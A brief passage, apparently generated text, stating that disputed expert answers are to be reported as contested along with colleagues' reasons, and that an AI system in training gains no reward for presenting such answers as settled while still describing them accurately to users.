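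When an expert defends an answer that colleagues reject, it should be reported as contested, along with the colleagues' reason for rejecting it. An AI system in training should get no reward for presenting such an answer as settled law, but it should be able to describe it correctly to a user who asks.
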